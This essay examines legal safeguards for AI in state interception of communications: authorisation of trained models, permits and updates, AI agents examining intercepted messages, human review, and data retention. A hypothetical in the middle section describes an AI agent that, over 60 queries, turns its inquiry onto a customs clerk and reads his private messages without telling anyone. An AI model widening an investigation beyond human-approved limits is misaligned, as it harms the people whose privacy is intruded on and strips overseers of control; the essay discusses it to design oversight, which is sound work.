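The last row is optimistic because messages that pass a filter tend to look more like the ones the agency wants, so the model would probably make more mistakes with them. Still, the row is a good reason to choose bearers carefully and to filter before using a model.

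Duroy and Scheinin's statistical objection to searching for unknown terrorists relies on the same arithmetic. Such a search can still be useful. Even in the first case, a flagged message is almost 900 times as likely to matter as one picked at random, and analysts who begin with the highest scores may do better than the average. The model is a good way to sort messages, but a terrible basis for suspecting someone. With only one right flag in 112, it is hard to see how it could meet the EU Court of Justice's condition that the results identify people who might reasonably be suspected.

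The model's errors would fall unevenly across people, which an average false positive rate does not show. A journalist's writing about terrorism will consistently resemble the training examples, so the model may wrongly flag the same person for months. The model could also make more mistakes with people who write in a language with few training examples.

The messages the model misses are even harder to count. In the first case, it leaves almost 100 million messages unflagged, including 100 that it should have flagged. Someone checking unflagged messages at random would have to read about a million to expect to find one of those 100. Reading that many would itself be a large intrusion, so an agency will usually have to estimate the detection rate from test collections, which may not resemble real traffic.

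### The volumes that courts have published

Real figures exist for only parts of the calculation. The European Court of Human Rights recorded that Britain used many thousands of selectors and made up to several thousand queries of related communications data in one week. The Swiss search passed on well under 0.1 per cent of the collected data.

None of these figures gives both the number of messages searched and the number that mattered, so outsiders cannot work out how often a British or Swiss search is right. The low Swiss percentage shows that the search discards nearly everything, but a bad search would do the same.

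The passenger data case comes closer. The EU Court of Justice noted that in 2018 and 2019, individual review found that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated checks were false matches. That figure combines database comparisons and searches by criteria, so it does not show how well the criteria worked alone. Airline bookings are also much tidier than intercepted messages. But the figure was measured on a real system, and an interception agency could likewise publish the share of flags that its analysts confirmed without naming any bearer or selector.

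## Independent authorisation before an AI system is used

Under the 2021 test, an independent body must approve the interception before it starts, so it must decide before the agency can run the search and find out how well it works. The body therefore has to rely on the agency's description. That description can be nearly complete for fixed selectors, but for a trained model it may leave out most of what determines whose messages an analyst sees.

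### What the authorising body has to know

In paragraphs 351 to 354 of *Big Brother Watch*, the European Court of Human Rights required the agency to tell the authorising body the purpose of the interception, the bearers it is likely to tap, and at least the types or categories of selectors. The authorising body needs to know the purpose and the bearers to judge whether tapping those routes is a necessary and proportionate way to pursue that purpose. An agency investigating arms smuggling through Karachi would struggle to justify tapping a cable that mostly carries traffic between Ireland and Iceland. The categories of selectors show what the agency will do with the traffic it intercepts.

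The Court required the authorising body to be independent of the executive. Ministers are badly placed to judge these requests because they set the agencies' priorities and use the resulting intelligence. But the Court called judicial authorisation an important but not necessary safeguard against arbitrariness, which fits its earlier cases. In *Weber and Saravia*, it accepted Germany's G 10 Commission, which is not a court. In *Roman Zakharov*, Russian law required judges to approve wiretaps, but the Court still found a violation, partly because the judges rarely tested the grounds for suspicion and the security services could tap lines without showing anyone a court order.

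How much the members of an authorising body know and whether they can refuse authorisation matter more than whether they are judges. For AI systems, a panel that includes an engineer may well protect people better than a judge alone, though the judgment does not require a panel to have technical members.

### How Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands authorise interception

The United Kingdom's old regime for bulk interception had no independent approval. Now a minister first decides whether a bulk warrant is necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner, who must hold or have held high judicial office, reviews that decision. The commissioner applies the principles of judicial review, asking whether the minister's conclusion was lawful rather than deciding afresh, but the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires the review to be careful enough to protect privacy. A commissioner who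 refuses approval must give written reasons, and the minister can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the oversight body, to decide. A warrant lasts six months.

In Sweden, the signals agency applies directly to the Foreign Intelligence Court, which itself grants the permit, also for up to six months. The hearings are secret. A privacy representative can read and comment on the file, but represents the public's privacy interests in general, not those of any particular person the interception might affect. In urgent cases the agency can grant itself a permit, but it must tell the court at once, and the court can revoke the permit.

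The Dutch system resembles the British one. A minister gives permission, and a review board, the TIB, then decides whether the permission is lawful. If the board finds it unlawful, the permission lapses. At least two of the board's three members must have long experience as judges, which leaves a seat for a technical expert. The Dutch Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017 also required the agencies to get permission and the board's approval, separately from those for the interception, to analyse intercepted metadata automatically to identify people or organisations.

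The British Commissioner and the Dutch board publish yearly figures, and both refuse only a small share of requests. The Swedish decisions are confidential. A low refusal rate is hard to interpret, because agencies may be writing careful applications, withdrawing weak ones after an informal warning, or facing a lenient reviewer. Figures on how often the reviewer made an agency narrow its request would be more informative.

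The British Commissioner's Technology Advisory Panel has also issued guidance on weighing AI in a proportionality assessment. This guidance can prompt useful questions, but the 2016 Act does not itself require an application to describe an AI model. The checklist that Janjeva and colleagues proposed would be a reasonable template for that description.

### France's permits for algorithms

France goes further and issues a permit for each surveillance algorithm. Article L. 851-3 of its Internal Security Code lets the state automatically search connection data (roughly what the Court calls related communications data) as they pass through telecoms networks. The EU Court of Justice considered these searches in *La Quadrature du Net*. Parliament allowed them as an experiment in 2015 and made them permanent in 2021. In *Actualisation de la programmation militaire* (2026), the law committee of the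 Sénat, the French upper house, describes the aim as detecting behaviour that may be a "weak signal" of a threat.

Parliament rewrote the article through *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (Journal officiel, 2026), and the new text sets out the procedure in detail.

Authorisation begins with a request from one of the specialised intelligence services. The permit must state the algorithm's "design parameters", which determine what it looks for and must suit its purpose. For example, if a service wants to find devices that hackers working for a foreign state have taken over, the parameters might describe a device that contacts a particular group of servers at regular intervals.

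The request goes to the CNCTR, an independent commission that oversees intelligence techniques. Its members include parliamentarians, senior judges and a telecoms specialist. The full commission meets to consider a new algorithm and has 30 days to give an opinion, or 45 if the algorithm uses complete web addresses. It previously had 72 hours, according to the Sénat.

The Prime Minister then decides, but cannot simply overrule the commission. If the commission objects and the Prime Minister authorises the algorithm anyway, nobody may run it until the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, has ruled. The same applies if the commission misses its deadline, and the Government cannot plead urgency to avoid the wait. The Court found approval by the executive inadequate in the British case, but the French procedure would probably satisfy the 2021 test because independent bodies can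 stop an algorithm before it starts.

Once the permit is in force, only the GIC, a unit under the Prime Minister, may run the algorithm. The GIC must immediately destroy any data that the algorithm does not flag, and the intelligence service that requested the algorithm cannot see the data it processes.

A hit does not reveal anyone's name. To learn whom it concerns, the service needs a second authorisation from the Prime Minister or a delegate, again after an opinion from the commission. The GIC then identifies the people and collects the related data. The service may use the data for 60 days, and the data must then be destroyed.

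The first permit lasts two months. A request to renew it must give the number of detections and analyse how relevant they were. If the algorithm uses complete web addresses, the request must also show that using them is still necessary and proportionate. The commission has seven days to respond.

The second authorisation may be the most useful part of the scheme for AI. GCHQ analysts could open a flagged message after recording a reason, whereas in France someone outside the service considers the hit while it is still anonymous. An algorithm that produces mostly false alarms therefore creates a lot of paperwork for the service using it. The Délégation parlementaire au renseignement (2026), a committee of deputies and senators that oversees intelligence, reported that the commission can also use requests for this authorisation to monitor the volume of alerts in real time.

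### Six algorithms in eleven years

The Délégation parlementaire au renseignement counted only eight algorithms that had gone through this procedure since 2017, six of which were still running in May 2026. Two of the eight began running in 2025, and the intelligence services expected to launch more in 2026. In June, Intelligence Online's *Techniques de renseignement* (2026) also put the number running at six and reported that the Government had sent parliamentary committees an assessment of how well the technique detects terrorist threats.

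An algorithm takes about eighteen months to design, and some have not produced the results the services hoped for. The Délégation thought it too early to draw conclusions, because algorithms need time to calibrate and Parliament had recently changed the permitted purposes and data. This is a fair reason to withhold judgement on the newer algorithms, but a weaker one for a technique in use since 2017. Without published hit rates, outsiders cannot tell whether even the successful algorithms find much.

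The full commission can take 30 days to scrutinise each algorithm carefully because it considers only one or two a year. It could not have done the same for every request in 2024, when the commission gave 14,316 opinions on ordinary telephone taps and 5,715 on a technique for getting data directly from people's devices.

The Délégation also praised the close dialogue between the commission, the GIC and the intelligence service while an algorithm is being designed. Early advice probably prevents bad designs, but the commission later gives its opinion on a design it helped to shape, and may find it awkward to object. The European Court of Human Rights criticised Sweden's Inspectorate for a similar overlap. The French procedure carries less risk because the Conseil d'État can also become involved, but only if the commission objects or stays silent.

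### The dispute over web addresses

A web address can reveal as much as a message. The address of a search results page often contains the words someone typed, and the address of a news article often contains its headline. The French commission calls such addresses "mixed" data, because one part helps route the connection and another indicates what the person was reading.

A 2021 French law let algorithms use complete web addresses. On 12 June 2025 the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution, struck this down while examining a new law on drug trafficking. It also rejected the new law's extension of algorithms to organised crime. According to the Sénat, the Council objected that the state could carry out large-scale analysis of data that might reveal the content of correspondence, and that Parliament had not limited this enough.

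The Government tried again in April 2026 with article 18 of a military programming bill. The bill allowed complete addresses in three situations:

- the address leads to material connected with the threat, such as a terrorist group's website;
- there are serious reasons to think that people are using the page for the threat, as with search queries that contain telling keywords;
- the address has technical features that may reveal a threat, such as a pattern typical of a certain kind of cyberattack.

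The Délégation parlementaire au renseignement supported this approach. It thought the obvious alternative, removing the part of the address that reveals content, was not technically feasible and would make the technique far less useful.

In *Amendement n°CL21*, Green deputies Iordanoff, Amirshahi and colleagues (2026) called the wording of the last situation particularly broad and proposed deleting it, but the amendment failed. Their concern is reasonable, because "technical features" could describe almost any regularity in an address. That wording might also best accommodate machine learning, since a model could find features no official had thought of.

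Parliament adopted the bill on 1 July 2026, and the Constitutional Council cleared it on 6 August, according to Großwald's *France's Updated LPM Is Law* (2026). Article 32 of the law of 16 August contains the algorithm provisions and keeps all three situations intact. The law also extends the use of algorithms to serious organised crime, including drug and arms trafficking and the laundering of their proceeds.

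It is unclear whether the Council examined article 32 in particular, which could matter later. Nobody asked the Council to review the 2021 law when Parliament passed it, and the law's rules on web addresses stayed in force for almost four years before the Council struck them down.

From 1 July 2029, the state may use algorithms only against terrorism, unless Parliament decides otherwise. By the start of that year, the Government must report on how it has used them for the wider purposes. The law also requires a report before 1 July 2026, but the President signed it into law after that date. One version of each report must describe the algorithms, but only the Délégation receives it.

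The dispute shows how much the input data matters for trained models. The Council objected to web addresses because of what they could reveal at scale, regardless of how the algorithm worked.

### What a permit for a trained model would have to state

The French algorithms appear to be written rules. The Délégation parlementaire au renseignement, whose members saw the parameters of some of them, describes an algorithm as a finite series of instructions based on the services' operational experience. It denies that any of the algorithms is a "black box". If that is right, the commission can read what each algorithm looks for.

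A trained model has no such instructions to read. It does have what engineers call "parameters", the numbers it learns in training, but a large model has billions of them. Even if an agency handed over all of them, the commission would still not know whose messages the model would flag. A useful permit would therefore have to describe how the model behaves.

The table sketches a permit for an invented model that looks for trade in weapons parts. All the figures are made up.

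| Part of the permit | What it might state |
|---|---|
| Task | Score messages on three named bearers and put the highest on the analysts' index. Keep no scores or labels for anyone else. |
| Data the model reads | Message content, sender, recipient and time. No location and no web addresses. |
| Training data | 20,000 messages that analysts had sorted into relevant and irrelevant, with the number in each language. |
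| Cut-off | A score of 0.8, and no more than 2,000 flagged messages a week. |
| Error rates | Finds at least 85 per cent of relevant test messages. Analysts confirm at least one flag in four. Separate results for each main language. |
| Tests | A team that did not build the model tests this exact version, then runs a two-month trial on one bearer. |
| Permitted changes | Updates that leave at least 95 per cent of flags the same. Anything larger needs fresh approval. |

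If the traffic changes so that many more messages score above 0.8, the weekly limit requires the agency to stop and find out why before its analysts read them all, a protection the cut-off score alone cannot provide. But the limit could also make the agency miss something in an emergency, so the permit would need a quick way to raise the limit.

The error rates are the hardest part, because the agency cannot know them before the model runs on real traffic. Test collections help, but they contain messages the agency already understands. This is a good reason to grant a short first permit and ask for results before renewing it, as France does, and the Swiss judges wanted short first approvals for the same reason. Analysts would still read innocent people's messages during the trial, so it makes sense to start with one bearer.

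An agency will probably have far fewer models than selectors, and each model could affect everybody whose messages cross a bearer. It is therefore reasonable to ask for much more information about a model than about a single email address, even if agencies object, as the British and Dutch Governments did about selectors, that so much detail would slow them down.

More seriously, the authorising body may accept the agency's figures because it cannot check them. A judge without technical training can see that a purpose is vague, but a claim that the model finds 85 per cent of relevant messages means little unless the body knows how the agency chose the test messages. The body would need its own technical staff and the right to run tests. The French commission has the access it would need for such tests, since the Journal officiel text gives it permanent, complete and direct access to the algorithms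 and the data they use.

An AI agent would need a different permit, because it writes its own searches. The permit could specify which collections the agent may search, which tools it may use, how many searches it may make for one task, and when it must stop and ask a person. The authorising body would then approve the agent's limits, much as it now approves categories of selectors. An agent is harder to test than a model that gives scores, because it can take a different route each time it receives the same task. Testers would have to repeat each task many times and count how often the agent went outside its limits.

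### Changes after approval

A permit describes a model as it is on a particular day, but agencies have good reasons to change the model afterwards. Targets adopt new code words, analysts point out mistakes, and engineers find security flaws. If an agency uses a language model from an outside company, the company may replace it every few months.

French legislators disagreed about how to renew authorisation for an algorithm whose design had changed. The National Assembly wanted the full first-time procedure to apply if the change to the algorithm's design parameters was important. The Senate's law committee thought this would cause confusion and make it harder to introduce minor changes quickly. It removed the rule and gave the commission seven days to consider renewals, instead of the 72 hours the Government had proposed.

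The final law follows the Senate's version. Under the Journal officiel text, the commission must be told of any change to an algorithm or its parameters and may make recommendations, but no provision states which changes require a new permit. Since the permit has to specify the parameters, one could argue that changing them always requires the Prime Minister's approval. That argument is less useful for a trained model, because the agency could retrain it on new examples without changing the permit's wording.

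British law leaves even more room for change. Under the 2016 Act, a Judicial Commissioner must approve any addition or change to the operational purposes in a bulk warrant. Replacing a list of selectors with a model, or one model with another, does not necessarily change those purposes, so it may not require this approval.

Requiring approval for every new version would be the safest rule in theory, but an agency that updated its model monthly would almost always be waiting for permission if each review took 30 days. It would either leave known faults in place or send the reviewers so many requests that they stopped reading them carefully. Approving only the system's purpose would avoid the delay but give up most of the control.

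A better solution is to approve a range of changes in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration already does for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan for future updates with its application, and updates within the approved plan need no new application. Medical devices are easier to monitor than secret surveillance because doctors and patients notice some failures, but advance approval does not depend on public scrutiny.

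The permit would have to define a small change by its effect on people, because the number of lines of code altered and the overall error rate are both poor guides. Suppose the old and new versions of a model each flag 1,000 messages in the same week's traffic, with the same share of correct flags. If only 700 messages are on both lists, analysts will now see 300 that the old version would not have flagged, even though every total in the permit is unchanged.

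To measure this, the agency has to run both versions on the same traffic. A system like the French one destroys unflagged data immediately, so the agency would have to run both versions at the same time and compare the two lists before deleting anything. The permit should allow such trial runs, but should bar analysts from opening messages that only the new version has flagged until someone has approved that version.

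An agency should always compare an updated model with the version that the independent body approved. If it compares each update only with the previous one, it could gradually replace the model without ever making a large change. If every update replaces a random 5 per cent of the flags, fewer than half of the original ones remain after fourteen updates. With fortnightly updates, this would take just over six months, about as long as a British or Swedish permit lasts.

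A model can become less accurate without being updated, because people start to write differently or move to another app. The agency would therefore have to keep measuring its results, and no approval given in advance can fully deal with this. Dutch legislators faced a similar difficulty with hacking operations, which change as the target reacts. A temporary act, in force since July 2024, covers investigations of states with offensive cyber programmes. It moved some checks from the review board to the supervisor, which can order the agencies to stop an operation that is under way. For a model that changes every few weeks, a supervisor with that power may protect people better than a more detailed application for approval.

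## Examination by human analysts and by AI systems

An agency with a permit to search intercepted messages must still decide which ones to open. In the British regime that the European Court of Human Rights judged in 2021, a human analyst always made that decision, and the rules on examination assumed this. An AI system can now open the messages and write a report about them.

### The human gate

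Analysts at GCHQ could open only messages on the index, and only after recording a reason. In it, they had to refer to a purpose the minister had certified and consider whether GCHQ could reasonably have got the information less intrusively (European Court of Human Rights, *Big Brother Watch*, paragraphs 384 to 391).

Analysts also had to record any likely intrusion on other people's privacy and how they would limit it. Access expired after a set period, and an analyst who wanted longer had to give reasons again. Regular audits checked that staff had filled in the records correctly and had asked only for material the certificate covered. Everyone who read the material needed security vetting and regular training in the law.

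At the end of the process, GCHQ could not write an intelligence report about a communication or the data attached to it unless an analyst had viewed it. Most of the other rules were in a published code of practice, but for this rule the Court seems to have relied on what the Government told it.

To open the email from Manchester to Karachi, an analyst might have written that the recipient was suspected of buying detonators, that the sender might be paying for them, and that she would leave any family news out of her notes. An auditor could later compare what she wrote with the certificate. If the email ended up in a report, at least one trained person had seen it and could answer questions about it.

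The Court considered these rules adequate, apart from the vague certificates and the faults it had already found in the control of selectors. It also noted that the certificate governed only what analysts could pick from the index, not what the searches put there, so even a careful analyst could be working from a badly chosen list.

### When a model reads first

*The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) says that US intelligence analysts already use language models to process raw collected data and draft reports. Whether the safeguard at the point of human examination still works depends on what the model does with the data before an analyst sees it.

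Translation changes the gate least, because the analyst still opens a particular message for a recorded reason. But if she doesn't read Urdu, she sees only the model's English. A model that translates "the parcel leaves on Friday" as "the parcel goes off on Friday" makes the message read like a bomb threat. Human translators make mistakes too, but the agency can ask a translator what else the phrase might mean, and a careful one will mention any doubt without being asked.

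Ranking affects the messages that nobody opens. GCHQ's analysts already left most matching items unread, so a person or a system had to rank them. If a model does it, the access records will show why the analyst opened the first twenty messages but not why the other 5,000 ranked lower. The order may also influence how she interprets what she reads. An ambiguous joke looks more sinister at the top of a list of suspected attackers than it would in a random sample.

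AI summaries are the hardest to fit into existing examination rules. If a model condenses 200 messages into one page and an analyst reads only that page, she has learned something from all 200, but it is doubtful that she has "viewed" any of them. An agency could use that doubt to claim that she needed no recorded reason for each message because she did not open it, and later claim that she had viewed enough to write a report.

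The better interpretation is that reading a summary counts as examining every message it summarizes, but not as viewing those messages for the purposes of a report. The agency would then need a reason that covers all 200 messages, which protects the people who wrote them. The analyst would also have to open the messages she relies on in her report, which protects anyone she might accuse in it.

Summaries can also protect privacy. Under the British code, agencies were to pass on extracts or summaries where these gave the recipient enough information. A summary that omits details of a sender's illness and marriage intrudes on him less than the full email, and a model can write one without an analyst reading those details. This protection depends on the model leaving out the right information.

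### An AI agent looks for an attacker

In a hypothetical case, an agency's searches have already placed 400,000 messages on the index. An analyst asks an AI agent who around Karachi port is planning an attack on shipping.

The agent begins with a search for messages about ships' timetables. It opens 800 of them, finds that several mention the same warehouse, and searches for the warehouse. After 37 queries its focus has shifted to a customs clerk, and its 38th query is his email address. It reads three months of his messages, including those to his wife and his doctor.

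By the end, the AI system has run 60 queries and opened 6,000 messages. It drafts a two-page report that cites nine of the messages and concludes that the clerk is passing timetables to an armed group and that his brother is not involved. The analyst reads the draft, opens three of the nine messages, and sends the report out.

| What happens | Stage | Records that would probably exist | Human decision required by the old British rules or the 2021 test |
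|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst sets the task | Before selection | The question and her reason for asking it | Hers |
| The agent writes queries | Selection | The queries, if the software logs them | A written justification for each new selector |
| The agent opens 6,000 messages | Examination | A list of the messages, if the software logs it | A recorded reason before opening each one |
| The agent searches for the clerk's address | Selection, now of a known person | One query among 60 | A justification, checked by a second person |
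| The agent drafts the report | Use | The draft and its nine citations | An analyst must have viewed the material |
| The analyst sends it out | Use | Her name and the time | Hers |

The analyst made only the first and last decisions. The old rules would have required an analyst to make the thousands in between. The most important of these was the decision to pursue the clerk, which shifted the agency's investigation from a port to him. The AI agent made that shift without telling anyone.

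The analyst could not have approved all the queries beforehand. The 38th query depended on messages the agent opened after the 37th, so selection and examination alternated throughout. She also could not sensibly have written a reason for each message. At two minutes each, 6,000 reasons would take 200 hours, and she would have copied and pasted most of them. But a single reason for the whole task is too weak, because "to find out who is planning an attack" would justify opening almost anything.

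A workable rule would make the agent stop for approval at certain points. The agent could open messages in batches, with a person approving each new line of inquiry and the number of messages to be opened. It would need a second person's approval before searching for the clerk, and again before reading messages that are obviously to a doctor. An agency in a hurry will find this annoying, so the rule could allow an emergency exception with a check the next morning, as long as the exception did not become routine.

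The analyst can check the report's accusation against the clerk by opening the nine messages, although in this case she opened only three. She cannot check the statement that the clerk's brother is not involved that way, because it depends on the agent having searched the other 5,991 messages properly and found nothing. Under a strict version of the old rule, the agency could not report this conclusion until an analyst had also done some searching.

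The agent improves on human analysts in some respects. A human team might have read several hundred people's messages to find the same nine. The software can also log every query it makes and every message it opens. But the log would show only what the agent did, so an auditor would still have to work out whether each step was justified.

### The American line between processing and querying

US agencies have already had to decide which automated steps count as a search. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let them collect the messages of targeted foreigners abroad, with help from American companies and without individual warrants. This is not bulk interception, because it starts with a selector, but the agencies store the messages, including many to and from Americans, and search them later.

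The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the rules for these searches. An analyst must have a foreign intelligence purpose, avoid overly broad terms and record a reason based on facts before running a query.

In 2023 the NSA revised its rules to distinguish "processing" from "querying". The US intelligence community's *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications* describes processing as making data intelligible or organising it, such as by labelling or indexing, before an analyst runs a query. According to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the Texas Law Review, an action is not processing if it presents information for a person to inspect. It is also not processing if software, with no person inspecting anything, produces information and makes "affirmative use" of it for investigation, analysis or prevention.

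The surveillance court accepted the distinction. It reasoned that inspecting or using the information raises the privacy concern, whether a person or an algorithm does it. It gave the example of software that puts an American on a no-fly list without human involvement. In 2024 it also approved a CIA system that mines data on arrival but returns results only in response to an analyst's query. The published opinions do not disclose what these systems are. The Texas note infers that they resemble a search engine with a language model, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

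Under this approach, labelling the 400,000 messages in the example would probably be processing. Picking out the clerk and drafting a report about him would be affirmative use, so the agent's searches would have to be justified much as an analyst's are. This approach is clearer than the old British wording, which concerned what "persons" read, but it allows very intrusive labels as long as they stay in the database until someone asks for them.

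The Texas note goes further and argues that the court has in effect required a human to start and justify every query. It reasons that current AI probably cannot give a fact-based justification before it has access to the data. This is unconvincing, because an agent can easily write a reason before its first search, based on the task, and base the next reason on what that search returned, as an analyst would. The reason might be poor or might not be the real one, but the rule as the note describes it does not specify who must write it. If the court or Congress wants a person to make the decision, one of them should require it explicitly.

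Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, is much less confident that the rules will remain effective. In *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, published by Just Security in July 2026, Patel considers Section 702 and Executive Order 12333, which permits bulk collection abroad without judicial supervision. Section 702's rules on searching for Americans take effect when somebody types an identifier, such as a name or an email address, so a search by meaning can bypass them. For example, a language model asked who is organising a protest can find the organiser without being given an identifier.

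Patel also discusses masking, the usual practice in US intelligence reports of replacing an American's name with a label such as "USP1". An analyst who wants the name must ask the agency that wrote the report, which checks the reason and logs its decision. A model that reads several reports together may work out who USP1 is without a request or an obvious record. The Swiss practice of anonymising people in Switzerland before passing intercepted messages to the intelligence service carries the same risk, because the service could follow the procedure for restoring names and still have software that guesses them.

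Patel's third concern is sourcing. US standards require finished intelligence reports to identify their sources well enough for a reader to check them, and to separate what is known from what the analyst infers. Patel doubts that a language model could meet these standards, since it generates text from statistical patterns and may give different answers to the same question.

That is right for a model answering from its training alone, but it is less of a problem for an agent that cites stored messages by number, because a reader can open those messages. Patel mentions systems that draw on a fixed set of sources as a possible improvement, but notes that they have not been proven effective in this setting.

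The American record is also a reason not to idealise human analysts as a safeguard. According to Just Security, the FBI searched databases containing Section 702 material for information about Americans millions of times. The surveillance court found the FBI's violations "persistent and widespread". Staff had looked up people arrested at protests and checked on political donors. These were ordinary searches by people who had rules to follow, and an AI agent that refused to run them would have protected privacy better.

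Outsiders cannot tell whether AI has made compliance better or worse. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) explains that surveillance can continue until March 2027 under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's existing certifications. EPIC, a US privacy group, has sued for an unpublished opinion of the court that describes "major compliance problems".

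### Whether a reviewer catches the mistakes

The usual remedy is to have a person check the machine's work, as the EU Court of Justice requires for automated matches. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined how well this works. He collected 41 documents, of which 23 were laws or bills, eight were policy guidance and ten concerned two disputed risk-scoring tools. Washington State, for example, allowed its agencies to use facial recognition in some high-impact decisions if those decisions were subject to "meaningful human review".

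The policy documents rarely cited evidence that human review works. According to Green, the vast majority of research suggests that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. Requiring a reviewer may make things worse, because it makes a bad system look safe and lets the agency blame a junior employee when something goes wrong.

Green wrote before ChatGPT, and many of his examples are risk scores, such as those judges use to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. A judge cannot check a score against the facts, since nobody yet knows what the defendant will do. The analyst in the port example has an easier job in this respect, because she has nine messages she can open.

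How much easier checking is depends on the kind of mistake the agent has made. If it has invented a meeting, the analyst will find out as soon as she opens the cited message. If it has mistranslated a sentence, she will notice only if she knows the language. And if it has overlooked a message in which the clerk explains that he sends the timetables to his cousin, a fisherman, the report can be wrong even though all nine citations are accurate. She could catch this only by looking for innocent explanations herself, which takes much longer than checking a draft.

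Patel adds that studies of automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too readily, suggest that analysts may give too much weight to a model's confident prose. Some judgements also cannot be checked. If the agency arrests the clerk and no attack follows, the report may have prevented one, or there may never have been a plot.

The volume of reports also matters. Suppose a unit's analysts used to write 100 reports a month, five of them seriously wrong. With an agent, the unit produces 1,000 drafts a month, and the same share, 50, are seriously wrong. Reviewers catch 60 per cent of these, so 20 wrong reports go out each month, four times as many as before. To get back to five, the reviewers would have to catch 90 per cent while reading ten times as many reports as the unit used to write.

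An agency can measure its reviewers' catch rate by putting known mistakes into some of the drafts, counting how many the reviewers find, and withdrawing those drafts before anyone acts on them. If reviewers find 60 of 100 such mistakes, their true catch rate is probably between 50 and 70 per cent. The test should include omissions and mistranslations as well as invented facts, with a separate result for each. Otherwise a high score on easy mistakes will hide how many of the others reviewers miss.

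The results would also show which working methods help. A reviewer might read the original messages before seeing the agent's conclusion, so that the draft does not shape her first impression. A second reviewer might be assigned to argue that the clerk is innocent. A daily limit on drafts would probably help most, but it would probably also be the least popular method among managers, because it would use up much of the time the agent saved.

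Green proposes that an agency be required to justify an algorithm in writing before using it for important decisions, and to show evidence that the planned human review works. The public would then have to approve its use. Secret agencies could not publish everything this requires, but the body that authorises interception could demand the same evidence. That would be reasonable, because an agency that relies on human review to make an AI agent acceptable should be able to say how often that review catches a mistake.

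### Journalists' and lawyers' messages

Some messages, such as those from a journalist's source, need protection even from a careful analyst, because a source who fears exposure may never make contact. This concern was behind the Court's 2021 finding that Britain had violated Article 10.

The European Court of Human Rights requires a judge or another independent body to approve a search in advance if the agency means to find confidential journalistic material or chooses search terms that make finding it highly probable. If an analyst comes across such material by accident, the agency needs similar approval to go on storing and examining it. The old British regime did not require approval in either case.

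The United Kingdom's 2024 remedial order follows this division and requires separate approvals from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner for searching and for keeping. According to the Council of Europe, the order covers both searches aimed at such material and searches "highly likely" to identify it, or to identify or confirm a source.

The first rule works with an AI agent if the agent can recognise a risky query. "Who has been talking to reporters about the port?" is obviously risky. A search for people who complain about port security is less obviously so, but it might well turn up a newspaper's source. Since the rule covers probable results as well as intentions, the agent would have to predict whether a query will identify a source, and stop if so. An analyst could also predict wrongly, but an agent could make more of these mistakes because it can write 60 queries in an afternoon.

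The second rule depends on somebody noticing that material is protected. A model can sometimes recognise such material before reading it, by checking the sender and recipient against a list of journalists' and lawyers' addresses. The list will miss freelancers and people who use a private account, and it would be troubling for an intelligence agency to hold one. Leaving the content unread may also fail to protect a source, because the fact that a civil servant wrote to a reporter can be enough to identify the leaker.

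Otherwise, the model has to read a message to determine whether it was allowed to read it. If 60 of the 6,000 messages in the port example are confidential, and a model recognises 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 2 per cent of the rest, it sets aside 54 confidential messages, misses the other six, and also sets aside about 119 messages that are not confidential. A person then has to sort the 173 flagged messages. This should not be the analyst on the case, because the filter is meant to keep confidential messages from her.

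Lawyers' messages are harder to classify because legal privilege, which protects confidential communication between lawyers and clients, depends on the message's purpose. A lawyer's email about a football match is not privileged, and in English law neither is a message that seeks legal help to commit a crime. A model cannot determine from the address whether a message is privileged, and even the full text may not show whether the client was asking how to obey the law or how to get round it.

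Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a senior official acting for the minister must approve searches aimed at finding legally privileged material, and the agency must tell the Commissioner if it keeps any after examination. A search for a journalist's source now needs independent approval in advance, while a search for a client's letter to a lawyer may need only the senior official's approval.

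An agency that uses an AI agent should run the filter before the agent reads anything. If the agent reads a privileged letter and the filter removes it an hour later, the letter may have influenced the agent's next twenty queries, and removing it from the database would not undo them. The agency would have to discard everything the agent did after opening the letter and start again from that point, which it can do only if the log records the order in which the agent opened the messages.

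## Keeping, deleting, training on and sharing intercepted data

If an agency trains a model on intercepted email and then deletes the email, the model keeps what it learned and may still contain some of the text. The storage and destruction rules in the 2021 test suit data that someone can locate and remove.

### How long Britain and Sweden could keep the data

The Court accepted the old British regime's rules on how long a bulk warrant lasted and how it was renewed. A warrant lasted six months for national security and three for serious crime. To renew it, the agency had to repeat the full application, assess what the interception had produced and explain why it should continue.

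The published rules on storage were looser. Agencies had to set a maximum storage period for each category of unanalysed material, normally no more than two years, and agree it with the Interception of Communications Commissioner. GCHQ actually used much shorter periods, but the Government disclosed them only in its submissions to the European Court of Human Rights.

| Material | Longest normal storage |
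|---|---|
| UK: messages checked only against strong selectors | None, unless they matched |
| UK: messages searched with complex queries | A few days, unless selected |
| UK: messages selected for examination | A few months, longer in exceptional cases |
| UK: related communications data that matched nothing | Several months |
| Sweden: unprocessed material containing personal data | One year |

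The Court accepted that Britain kept related communications data longer than content, but it wanted the actual retention periods set out in public rules. It called this "desirable" for content and considered it necessary for related communications data, because nobody reading the code of practice could have known that a different period applied to these data.

British law also required agencies to destroy every copy, extract and summary once they no longer needed it for an authorised purpose. They could keep material that was "likely to become necessary", a phrase the law did not define. The Court did not think this weakened the safeguards much, because only vetted staff who needed the material could see it. The phrase matters more if an agency trains models, because almost any message might one day be useful as a training example, and the agency could cite the phrase to justify keeping nearly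 everything.

### What a trained model keeps

Training adjusts a language model's numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word of its training text. Most of what the model learns is general, such as how people write about shipments. But it can also memorise passages, which means it can reproduce them word for word. Researchers have got some published models to produce long stretches of well-known books almost verbatim. Memorisation is more likely in larger models and for text that appears many times in the training data.

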